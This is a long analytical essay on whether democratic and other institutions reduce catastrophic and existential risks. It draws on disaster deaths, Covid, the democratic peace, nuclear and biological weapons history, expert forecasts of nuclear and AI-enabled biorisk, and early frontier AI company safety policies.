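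Researchers who compare countries often combine several of these features into a single democracy score. If free speech lowers deaths and slow decision-making raises them, the score may show little connection with deaths even though both features have large effects. Even if the connection were strong, researchers couldn't tell from the score alone which feature was responsible.

### Deaths from natural disasters

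Natural disasters allow a more direct test, since earthquakes and storms strike countries with every kind of government. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied annual deaths from disasters in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

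This fits selectorate theory and the argument from error correction. An earthquake kills far more people when buildings collapse, and a government can reduce the danger by writing and enforcing building codes. To write the codes, a government has to want to protect people, and to enforce them it also needs inspectors who don't take bribes, so regime type and state capacity both matter here.

Wealth makes it harder to know how much of the difference comes from democracy. Suppose a disaster kills 100 people on average in a poor country and 10 in a rich one, whatever the regime. If 80% of democracies are rich and 80% of autocracies are poor, the average disaster kills 28 people in a democracy and 82 in an autocracy. Democracies look about three times as safe, but in this example the whole difference comes from wealth.

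Comparing countries without adjusting for income may exaggerate the effect of democracy, so researchers usually compare countries with similar incomes. But 80,000 Hours thinks that liberal democracy seems to help economies grow. If it does, this adjustment removes some of the benefit that researchers are trying to measure, and may understate democracy's effect.

Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, reports that earlier studies linked lower death tolls to lower inequality and less corruption, as well as to higher incomes and democracy. Costa asks whether repression has a separate effect. It could, because people who fear the police may not report a cracked dam or criticise a useless evacuation plan. If so, a country without competitive elections might still save lives by protecting its critics.

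Autocracies may also hide deaths, since a government that controls the press can report a smaller number. The true difference between regimes would then be larger than the recorded one. This bias is the opposite of the one wealth introduces, so it is risky to assume that the errors in such comparisons all favour democracy.

A bigger difficulty is that earthquakes are very unlike existential catastrophes. Earthquakes are familiar, and a country can learn from its last one or from a neighbour's. The damage is mostly local, so rescuers can come from elsewhere. An engineered pandemic could reach every country at once, before anyone had experience of it. Porter and Gibbons cite a similar limit in environmental policy, where Stefan Wurster argues that democracies do better mainly on problems that are local and technically easy to solve. Kahn's results are decent evidence that democracies protect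 people from ordinary disasters, but much weaker evidence that they would prevent an existential catastrophe.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 was closer to the kind of event that worries Bostrom and Ord, because it was global and new. It also struck almost every country within a few months, which makes their governments easier to compare.

Democracies and other regimes did not clearly differ in how quickly they responded to COVID-19. Governments of nearly every kind closed their schools in the spring of 2020. Among researchers who compared how quickly governments introduced restrictions, some found that democracies were slower, some that they were more decisive, and others that regime type made no difference. An early lockdown is also a poor measure of success on its own, because a government might close schools promptly and then fail to test people or protect its hospitals.

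Deaths are a better measure, but official counts of Covid deaths depend on how many people a country tested and how honestly it reported the results. Excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number that would normally occur, avoid part of this problem. If a country would normally have 100,000 deaths in a year but records 120,000, its excess is 20,000. If it attributes only 5,000 deaths to Covid, the other 15,000 may include Covid deaths that the official count missed and deaths from other effects of the pandemic, such as full hospitals.

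Excess deaths are harder to hide than confirmed deaths from a disease, because a government would have to hide the funerals as well as the test results. But excess deaths can be calculated from death records only where officials record most deaths and publish the totals. Elsewhere, researchers have to estimate them from data such as income and the age of the population, so comparisons between regimes depend partly on the assumptions in those estimates, particularly for the most secretive regimes.

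Covid was far more dangerous to old people, and many rich democracies have old populations, so a comparison that ignored age could make democracies look worse than they were. Ignoring wealth could make them look better. Geography also matters, since an island can close its borders more easily than a country in the middle of a continent.

Public trust could matter more than any of these formal institutions. In a pandemic, a government needs people to stay home when they have symptoms and to accept a vaccine, and it can't watch them all. A democracy whose citizens distrust each other might do worse than an autocracy whose citizens cooperate. Democracy might still help if honest government builds trust over decades, but an election in a distrustful country would not create that trust in time for the next pandemic.

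The Covid evidence therefore doesn't clearly show that democracies did better or worse than other regimes. For the influence claim, differences within each group may matter as much as the averages. If some democracies handle an emergency well and others badly, institutions can matter a great deal even when regime type predicts little.

### Wars between democracies

The evidence from war is more favourable to democracies. Established democracies have rarely or never fought each other, depending on how strictly one defines "established democracy" and "war". Political scientists call this the democratic peace. It matters for existential risk mainly through its effect on wars between great powers.

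Several explanations for peace between democracies are plausible. Voters suffer when their country goes to war and may be especially reluctant to attack another democracy. Leaders who settle disputes at home by bargaining may expect the same of each other. Open debate makes it harder for a democracy to bluff or prepare a surprise attack, so its promises are easier to believe.

The pattern could also have other causes. Many democracies have been rich and traded with each other, and during the Cold War many were allies against the Soviet Union. Porter and Gibbons note that many scholars attribute the peace and prosperity of democracies to liberal institutions more broadly, rather than to voting. If those scholars are right, a country that kept its courts and markets open without competitive elections might be just as peaceful. Causation may also run the other way, since democracy is easier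 to maintain in a peaceful region.

Even if democracy causes the peace, it does so only between democracies. Five great powers form ten pairs. If only one of the five is a democracy, no pair has this protection. With three democracies, three pairs have it, and with four, six do. Promoting democracy in a single country may therefore do little for peace until its rivals are democracies too.

The democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, is a good reason to think that institutions affect existential risk. But it gives little guidance on how a democracy should deal with a hostile autocracy, and the most dangerous pair of states in the last century, the United States and the Soviet Union, included only one democracy. Wars between great powers are also so rare that a few events could change the finding.

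### Why governments of every kind underprepare

The arguments and evidence suggest that democracies have some advantages in guarding against catastrophe. But democracies still protect people poorly, for reasons that also apply to other governments.

Prevention is hard to see. People who receive food and money after a flood know that the government helped them, but if it builds a barrier beforehand and no flood comes, they may conclude that it wasted the money. The table shows the chance that a disaster will strike while a leader is in power, for a leader who expects to serve four years and one who expects to serve twenty. This is also the chance that the leader will be there to take the credit for preparing or the blame for failing to.

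| Average frequency of the disaster | Four years in power | Twenty years in power |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 8% | 33% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.4% | 2% |

A secure autocrat has a better reason than an elected leader to prepare for a 50-year flood, so the argument that dictators can plan for the long term is reasonable for disasters like this. An autocrat who fears a coup next month, however, may plan less far ahead than an elected leader. Neither a secure autocrat nor an elected leader has much selfish reason to prepare for a thousand-year disaster, because both will almost certainly be gone before it happens.

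Officials describe similar pressures. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the European Commission or the United Nations, and others were from companies and civil society groups. Most doubted that existing policies could deal with a global catastrophe. One UN specialist in health security said in early 2020 that if a crisis came the next day, it would be too late.

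Some of the reasons they gave were political. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding because their work concerns whole populations rather than particular events, and because officials treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception. But elections can't explain everything. An official at an intergovernmental body said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization, neither of which has voters, respond to their member states, the daily news and competition from rival agencies. An interviewee at a large AI company expected the company to keep reacting to events as well, on at least one political issue.

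Others blamed too little time and the lack of a common language. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can't think beyond the next task. Another said that when a health ministry asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness", the finance officials want to know what the word means and what return they will get. There is no standard definition to give them. These problems may be easier to fix than corruption or ignorance.

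Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and those contacts' recommendations, which gave them access to senior officials but not a representative sample. They didn't set out to compare democracies with autocracies, so their interviews can't show whether democracies are worse. The interviews are most useful as evidence of how preparation fails, particularly in Western governments and international bodies.

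Short-termism isn't needed to explain how much governments neglect prevention. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what people would pay for its effects, may justify far more spending on it. Forethought and Jones calculate enormous sums for avoiding a small risk of death, even without counting foreigners or anyone born later.

A government could therefore do much more for existential safety by applying the standards it already uses for road safety or pollution. This has a political advantage over appeals to future generations, because Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are, while the cost-benefit argument relies only on their interest in protecting themselves. However, officials would have to accept an estimate of a very small change in an uncertain risk. The argument also justifies much less than Bostrom's does, because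 most of the people he wants to protect have not been born and can't pay for protection.

### Could reform make governments look further ahead?

Some reformers do want governments to count those people. Harris, in *Summary*, describes four reforms that Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed in 2021:

- Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and estimate the effects of policies. They would hire staff without politicians' involvement, and the government would have to respond to their advice.
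- A permanent futures assembly of randomly chosen citizens would represent future generations. Members might serve for two years, long enough to learn the subject but perhaps too short for lobbyists to win them over. They could call experts and set their own agenda.
- Posterity impact statements would estimate how new laws would affect future generations. Governments might also have to buy insurance for especially risky policies.
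- An upper house for future generations would have to approve legislation alongside the existing lower house. Its members would be randomly chosen citizens and experts, most of them fairly young. Decades later, they would receive pensions that depended on how well their cohort had served future people.

John and MacAskill trace short-termism to a lack of concern, a lack of knowledge and political incentives against foresight. Their proposed institutes would mainly supply knowledge, while the citizens' assembly would remove the pressure to win elections and raise money. The pensions are the most direct attempt to give members a reason to care.

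Public choice theory, which treats voters and officials as people pursuing their own interests, suggests how these institutions could fail. A company that wants weak regulation has a strong incentive to influence the research institute, and future generations can't hire lobbyists to oppose it. Keeping politicians out of appointments would help, though somebody still has to choose the staff. Selecting an assembly by lot makes it harder to capture in advance, but its members would lose nothing by ignoring their instructions and voting for whatever helped them now.

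Opponents of a policy could also use impact statements to obstruct it. Opponents of new housing or power lines already use environmental reviews to delay projects, often for reasons that have little to do with the environment. A posterity statement would be even easier to misuse, because nobody can check a forecast about the year 2200 in time to punish its author. Enforcement may also be weak if it is left to voters, since their inattention made the statements necessary.

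The pensions and the insurance are particularly weak against extinction, because a member who helps to cause it won't be alive to lose the pension, and no insurer will be alive to pay a claim. A pension is better suited to rewarding someone for improving schools or avoiding a debt crisis, provided success is measured well. An insurance premium could still discourage a dangerous policy if the government had to pay it in advance. In practice this would be a tax on risk, and an official would have to set the rate without any record of past extinctions.

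Porter and Gibbons worry that reforms meant to give the future more weight in democratic decisions may merely replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism. They are most hopeful about randomly selected bodies, whose members could hear from experts and spend time on a subject, but they doubt that such bodies would get more than advisory powers. They also suggest that a body might do better if it screened out especially ignorant or irrational people. That would require a test of political competence, though, and whoever wrote the test would have considerable power over the result.

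The reforms could still be useful despite these objections. A research institute could be captured on some subjects and still warn a government about a gap in its pandemic plans. The cheaper proposals are also easy to reverse, so a country could try one and abolish it if it failed. An upper house with a veto is much riskier, because it could block good laws as well as bad ones and could veto a law to abolish it.

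Nathan and Hyams found that their interviewees didn't spontaneously suggest new bodies to represent the future. They put more hope in changing scientists' incentives, working outside government and getting particular officials to pay attention. One described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on a possible catastrophic risk, even though the member of Congress neither understood the subject nor cared much about it.

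That kind of success is possible when a government has simply neglected a risk, but less likely when it has a reason to let the danger persist. The director of one non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that if one country regulates a technology on its own, businesses may move to places with weaker rules. A futures assembly could persuade its own parliament to accept that loss, but it would have no authority over the country that gained the business.

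## What do nuclear and biological weapons show about how much policy matters?

Governments have managed nuclear and modern biological weapons for about eighty years, longer than any other technology that could kill on the same scale. So historians can study how particular regimes and armies handled these weapons and what effect treaties had, rather than inferring this from how countries cope with earthquakes.

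### Why did only one superpower stop making biological weapons?

The United States started a biological weapons programme during the Second World War and ran it for more than 25 years. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

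In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the military was responsible. He had been the region's party chief in 1979. American and Russian scientists later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

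Openness explains part of the contrast between the two countries. By 1969, American journalists, scientists and members of Congress were criticising the chemical and biological programmes, partly because thousands of sheep had died near a nerve-agent test site in Utah. A CIA official later kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order, and a Senate committee made this public in 1975. The Soviet Union had no such committee, and Western governments learned how large its programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

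Democracy is a weaker explanation of Nixon's decision itself. The United States had been a democracy throughout the quarter of a century it made these weapons, and in 1950 its military secretly sprayed bacteria it thought harmless over San Francisco to see how an attack would spread. Nixon acted on a review inside the executive branch and didn't need a vote in Congress. His advisers thought biological weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. An autocrat could have reasoned the same way. The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, so this reasoning can't explain why only the United States stopped.

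The treaty explains even less, because Nixon acted before it existed and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. Soviet secrecy made cheating easy, but it doesn't explain why the Soviets wanted to cheat. They may have suspected that the Americans were cheating too, and ambitious biologists may have pushed for the work to get military money for their laboratories. With only two countries to compare, historians can't say how much each of these factors mattered.

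Giving up biological weapons did not make American laboratories safe either. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence institute.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no system for checking whether its members obey it. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) compares it with the chemical weapons treaty, using figures from about 2019. The chemical treaty had an organisation with around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million to oversee it and carry out inspections, while the biological convention had a support unit of three people.

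Biological weapons programs are harder to inspect, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Negotiators still spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. A democracy thus helped to block an institution that might have caught another secret program like Biopreparat. The convention does let a country complain to the UN Security Council about a violation, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

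Inspections might have slowed the Soviet programme and made it more expensive to hide. They would do less against a few people in a rented laboratory. A government could find such a group only with something closer to the global policing that Bostrom has considered.

The ban may still discourage governments that would otherwise have started a programme. Rhodes and Kemp think the norm against these weapons remains strong, despite some worries that it is eroding. But the convention's successes are much harder to document than its failures, because a government that never considers building a weapon leaves no record of having been deterred.

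### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Kennedy's numbers described what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, though people sometimes cite them as a failed prediction. We would expect fewer countries to have the bomb than he warned of if those efforts worked, but also if most countries never wanted it.

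The main result of these efforts was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they accept inspections of their civilian reactors and fuel. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

Comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect. Suppose that 5% of members later seek the bomb, compared with 30% of non-members. The treaty may still not have changed any country's mind, because countries that want a bomb have a reason to stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined and then left. Iraq had a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Governments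 then gave the inspectors wider powers.

Other causes slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Fissile material is hard to make, and American allies could rely on American weapons instead of building their own. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to stop their weapons work. Alliances are political institutions too, so crediting them rather than the treaty does not help the influence claim, but it does make it harder to say which institution a reformer should copy.

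### Which governments try to build the bomb?

For years, most researchers found that regime type hardly affected whether a country sought nuclear weapons, which was surprising given that democracies rarely fight each other. Some suspected that democracy encouraged proliferation, because the bomb is often popular with voters. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that earlier researchers missed an effect of regime type because they treated all dictatorships alike.

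In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. In other autocracies, a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader or remove him, as the Soviet party removed Khrushchev. A personalist dictator has an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons, because they can deter invasion without strengthening an army that might overthrow him. He also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or to foreign sanctions.

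An earlier draft, Way and Weeks (2012), gives the share of years between 1946 and 2009 in which each type of government was pursuing nuclear weapons. It uses two lists of programme dates, from Jo and Gartzke and from Singh and Way, because scholars disagree about cases such as Egypt and Libya. Countries drop out of the data once they have a weapon.

| Programme dates from | Personalist regimes | All other regimes | Ratio |
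|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Singh and Way | 7.0% | 2.1% | 3.3 |

These are raw rates, and personalist regimes may differ in other ways that make the bomb attractive. Way and Weeks therefore add statistical controls, and report that the difference remains with either list and with many kinds of model. Their main models do not control for conditions that a personalist ruler may cause, such as a lack of allies, because controlling for them would hide part of the ruler's effect.

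The effect of a ratio of two or three on the world depends on how common such regimes are. If they made up a fifth of all regimes and the whole difference were causal, replacing them all with other kinds of regime would reduce the years spent pursuing nuclear weapons by only a sixth to a third. Five of today's nine nuclear powers (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) were democracies when they built their first weapons.

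In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a study of Iraq and Libya, Braut-Hegghammer notes that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to obtain them. They dominate decisions at the expense of the formal state institutions that a large engineering project needs. Outsiders who helped such a government build state capacity, without changing who controlled it, could therefore make proliferation more likely.

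The leader may also matter more than the regime. Fuhrmann (2015) reports that leaders who once fought in a rebellion are especially prone to seek nuclear weapons. If former rebels often become personalist dictators, researchers may attribute an effect of the leader to the regime. But institutions influence what kind of person reaches power and how many people can stop them afterwards, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

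### Accidents in a democracy's arsenal

Once a country has nuclear weapons, it has to avoid using them by mistake. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how well the United States had managed this. He tested two theories about accidents with dangerous technology. Optimists believe that an organisation can avoid almost all serious accidents if it puts safety first, installs backups and learns from its errors. Pessimists believe that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and people have little time to intervene.

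Sagan found a long series of close calls in military records, although the United States' record of no accidental nuclear wars or explosions had seemed to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in neighbouring Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

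Backup systems sometimes added to the danger. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the base, or if one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

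Sagan also found that the organisations learned less than the optimists assumed. Units had reasons to hide mistakes or blame an operator, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking. The argument that democracies correct their errors depends on people outside the government hearing about them, but voters couldn't punish a general for a false alarm that he had classified and that they could read about only when officials released the documents decades later. Sagan did not have similar access to Soviet files, so we can't use his evidence to rank the two systems, but it does refute the idea that a democratic government makes its own weapons safe.

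### A false alarm in September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground-based radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been at most about half sure. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

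Soviet procedures gave some protection against a false alarm. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors could wait for radar data before deciding, so a warning from him would not necessarily have led to war. But the procedures also required him to pass on an alert that his computers rated as highly reliable, and they left the leadership only minutes to respond.

Petrov himself decided to distrust the computers. It was a good judgement, and it depended partly on his training as an engineer. He believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack.

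Petrov's presence that night was therefore partly luck, and so was the size of the false attack. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Petrov's reasoning about numbers would not have helped with an apparent attack that large. The officers stood down mainly because they routinely checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

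Institutions can make a country less dependent on an officer like Petrov recognizing a false alarm. They can require independent sensors, train operators to expect malfunctions, and give leaders more time to decide. But no procedure covers every malfunction, and leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm.

### How much does survival prove?

An episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast describes a report by Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville on 60 historical incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war. If each had a 0.1% chance of escalating, the chance of getting through all 60 was 94%. At 1% each, it was 55%, and at 5% each, it was 5%. The fact that none escalated is therefore strong evidence against the 5% figure. It is not very surprising at 0.1%, which implies excellent safeguards, or at 1%, which implies roughly even odds of avoiding nuclear war.

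The absence of nuclear war over the whole period is similarly ambiguous. If the annual risk had been 1%, the chance of eighty years without one would still have been 45%.

Bostrom raised a further problem for extinction risks, which is that only survivors can look back. Suppose 100 planets have careful governments and 100 have careless ones, and 95 of the careful and 50 of the careless survive their first eighty years with nuclear weapons. Historians on all 145 surviving planets will write that their governments avoided disaster. A historian who knew only these proportions should think it 66% likely that her planet's government was careful, not much more than the 50% she would have started with. Some philosophers would reject even that increase if there were only one planet, because its historian could never have observed its extinction.

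A nuclear war that left hundreds of millions of people alive is different, because the survivors would know it had happened. So the absence of such wars is ordinary evidence about how well governments have managed their arsenals.

### Nuclear risk with and without six policies

Researchers can't use history to separate the effects of policy from luck, so some ask forecasters to do it. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

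Participants then said how their estimates would change if governments adopted each of six policies. The table gives the median answers. The last two columns show how likely each group thought governments were to adopt the policy, on a schedule that assumes a decision within about three years.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
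|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratified ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| No sole authority for the US president to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

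The two favourites are modest reforms. The network would give the leaders of every nuclear power a secure way to talk during a crisis, one-to-one or as a group. In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways a false alarm, fault or human error could lead it to use its weapons, as Sagan did for the United States. Doubters replied that some states ignore the hotlines they already have, and that accidents contribute little risk compared with deliberate escalation.

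If the median forecasts are roughly right, the influence claim is false for nuclear war, since a few policies could remove about half of the danger. But the forecasters don't expect governments to adopt them. The experts' median estimates for the network are a 15% chance of adoption and a 25% cut in risk if it is adopted. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of less than 4%. Better institutions might matter mainly by making governments more likely to adopt such policies. The median expert thought that giving a non-profit organisation $500 million to promote the network would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%.

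The median participant thought that neither an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first nor summits between rivals would make a difference. Some participants, 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters, thought that ending the American president's sole authority would increase the risk by slowing the country's response or making its threats less credible. More experienced experts tended to expect less from policy.

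There are several reasons to be cautious about the 50%. The middle half of the experts expected the six policies together to cut the risk by anywhere from 31% to 80%. Few participants came from Russia's or China's part of the world. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts think stronger arsenals would do more to prevent war. The questions also covered only wars that kill 10 million people or more, and a policy might be better or worse at preventing the far larger war that could end civilisation.

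Forecasters may also give these measures too much credit, because a world in which all nuclear powers had agreed to them would probably already be friendlier. A forecaster asked to imagine that world may lower the estimate partly because of the friendlier relations that made the agreement possible.

### Engineered epidemics with and without safeguards

The institute used a similar method to study biological risk from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

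According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert's answers were as follows.

| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards would require AI companies to keep their most capable models closed and make the models' restrictions hard to bypass. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. Both need a government able to enforce them, and screening needs several governments, because customers could otherwise order from a country without the rule.

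This is a large effect for ordinary regulation, which requires neither a change of regime nor a world government. But the estimate assumes that the safeguards work as described. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall every copy, so a rule adopted late may achieve much less than the same rule in force from the beginning.

The experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve. They estimated the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

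An experiment then produced a surprise in the other direction. The non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

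So the models did better on written questions than forecasters expected, but helped beginners in the lab less than they expected. Anyone who judged the danger by the test scores would have overestimated it, at least for the models of that time. Later models may help more. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

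### Do better scientific institutions make science safer?

DNA screening targets a single danger. Improving science as a whole, through better ways of funding and checking research, might also make it safer. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) examines this possibility using an economic model that weighs the health and income gains from science against the chance that it leads to engineered pandemics sooner.

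Clancy was surprised to find that the reduction in risk from better institutions hardly changed his totals. He had expected better institutions to help, because they might favour defensive technology over offensive and make governments more capable of responding to an attack. With superforecasters' estimates of the danger, an extra year's worth of progress has the same value whether or not it comes from better institutions that also reduce the risk. With specialists' estimates, progress that comes from such institutions is worth 6% more.

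The size of the effect depends on Clancy's assumption that a year of better science would reduce the risk from engineered pandemics by the same proportion as a year of science reduces the death rate. He estimates that a year of science adds about 0.19 years to a life expectancy of 72.8, which corresponds to a 0.26% fall in the death rate. A reduction that small could hardly have changed the totals much. Clancy calls it arguably a lower bound, since scientists respond strongly to emergencies. After May 2020, for example, about 5% of all new academic papers were about Covid-19.

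For extinction, the assumption matters more. Clancy calculates that a reform which speeds science up by a year lowers the overall risk of extinction only if it also cuts the annual risk by about 2%, because it brings the dangerous period forward by a year. That is nearly eight times the reduction he assumes. Nobody has measured how such reforms affect the danger, so his result is a reason to doubt that general improvements in science will make extinction much less likely, but not to doubt targeted ones. In the biorisk forecasts, the safeguards cut the annual risk by about two-thirds without speeding up research.

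### How far to trust the forecasts

Clancy's conclusions about extinction depend heavily on whose forecasts he uses. He takes them from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risks and revised their estimates. Even after the debate, the specialists' estimates implied an annual extinction risk from engineered pandemics about 143 times that of the superforecasters. Forecasters can disagree far more than this. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

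Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that people who worried more about AI also gave higher odds to asteroids and supervolcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. Another is that tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This pattern is less clear among the nuclear experts. The third who best predicted their colleagues' median estimate of catastrophe put the risk at 2%, the middle third at 0.5% and the bottom third at 25%. But experts who best predicted their colleagues' views on nearer events, such as whether Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe. Predicting colleagues' answers is also a different skill from predicting war.

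Past forecasts help only a little. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but if the true chance was 20%, there would be no attack four times out of five. The laboratory trial is a better test because it had a definite result, and the superforecasters' median of 16% for the novices with AI was closer to that result than the virologists' 40%. But the groups were small, and an eight-week experiment is much easier to predict than the next two decades of nuclear politics.

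Estimates of what a policy would achieve are the hardest to check. If governments build the crisis network and no nuclear war happens by 2045, nobody will know whether one would have happened without it. The nuclear experts and superforecasters disagreed fivefold about the risk but roughly agreed that six policies would halve it. That agreement is mildly encouraging, but it may only reflect shared intuitions about hotlines, since many in both groups cited the same few events, above all the Cuban missile crisis. Their ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than their percentages, because both groups put the network and the failsafe reviews at the top despite disagreeing about how much either would help. These two policies are also cheap enough to be worth trying even if they reduce the risk by only a fifth as much as the median expert expects.

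## How have institutions dealt with frontier AI so far?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, provides more direct evidence than forecasts about policies no government has adopted, which are hard to check. In 2025 and 2026, companies and governments wrote rules for frontier AI, rewrote them and sometimes broke off work because of them as the technology advanced. If the influence claim is true, these rules should have had little effect on how dangerous that advance was.

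Useful tests of each rule are whether it worked before anyone suffered harm, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether competition overrode it. A rule has to change developers' behaviour to make an existential catastrophe less likely, but even one that does well on all three tests may not reduce that risk.

### Promises that companies make to themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge and rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

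Anthropic's old pledge was meant to take effect before any harm occurred, but nobody outside the company could enforce it, and Anthropic dropped it under competitive pressure. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because stopping alone might let a less careful developer take the lead. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure could also mislead governments that relied on it. But the new policy gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is when the race model implies that caution matters most.

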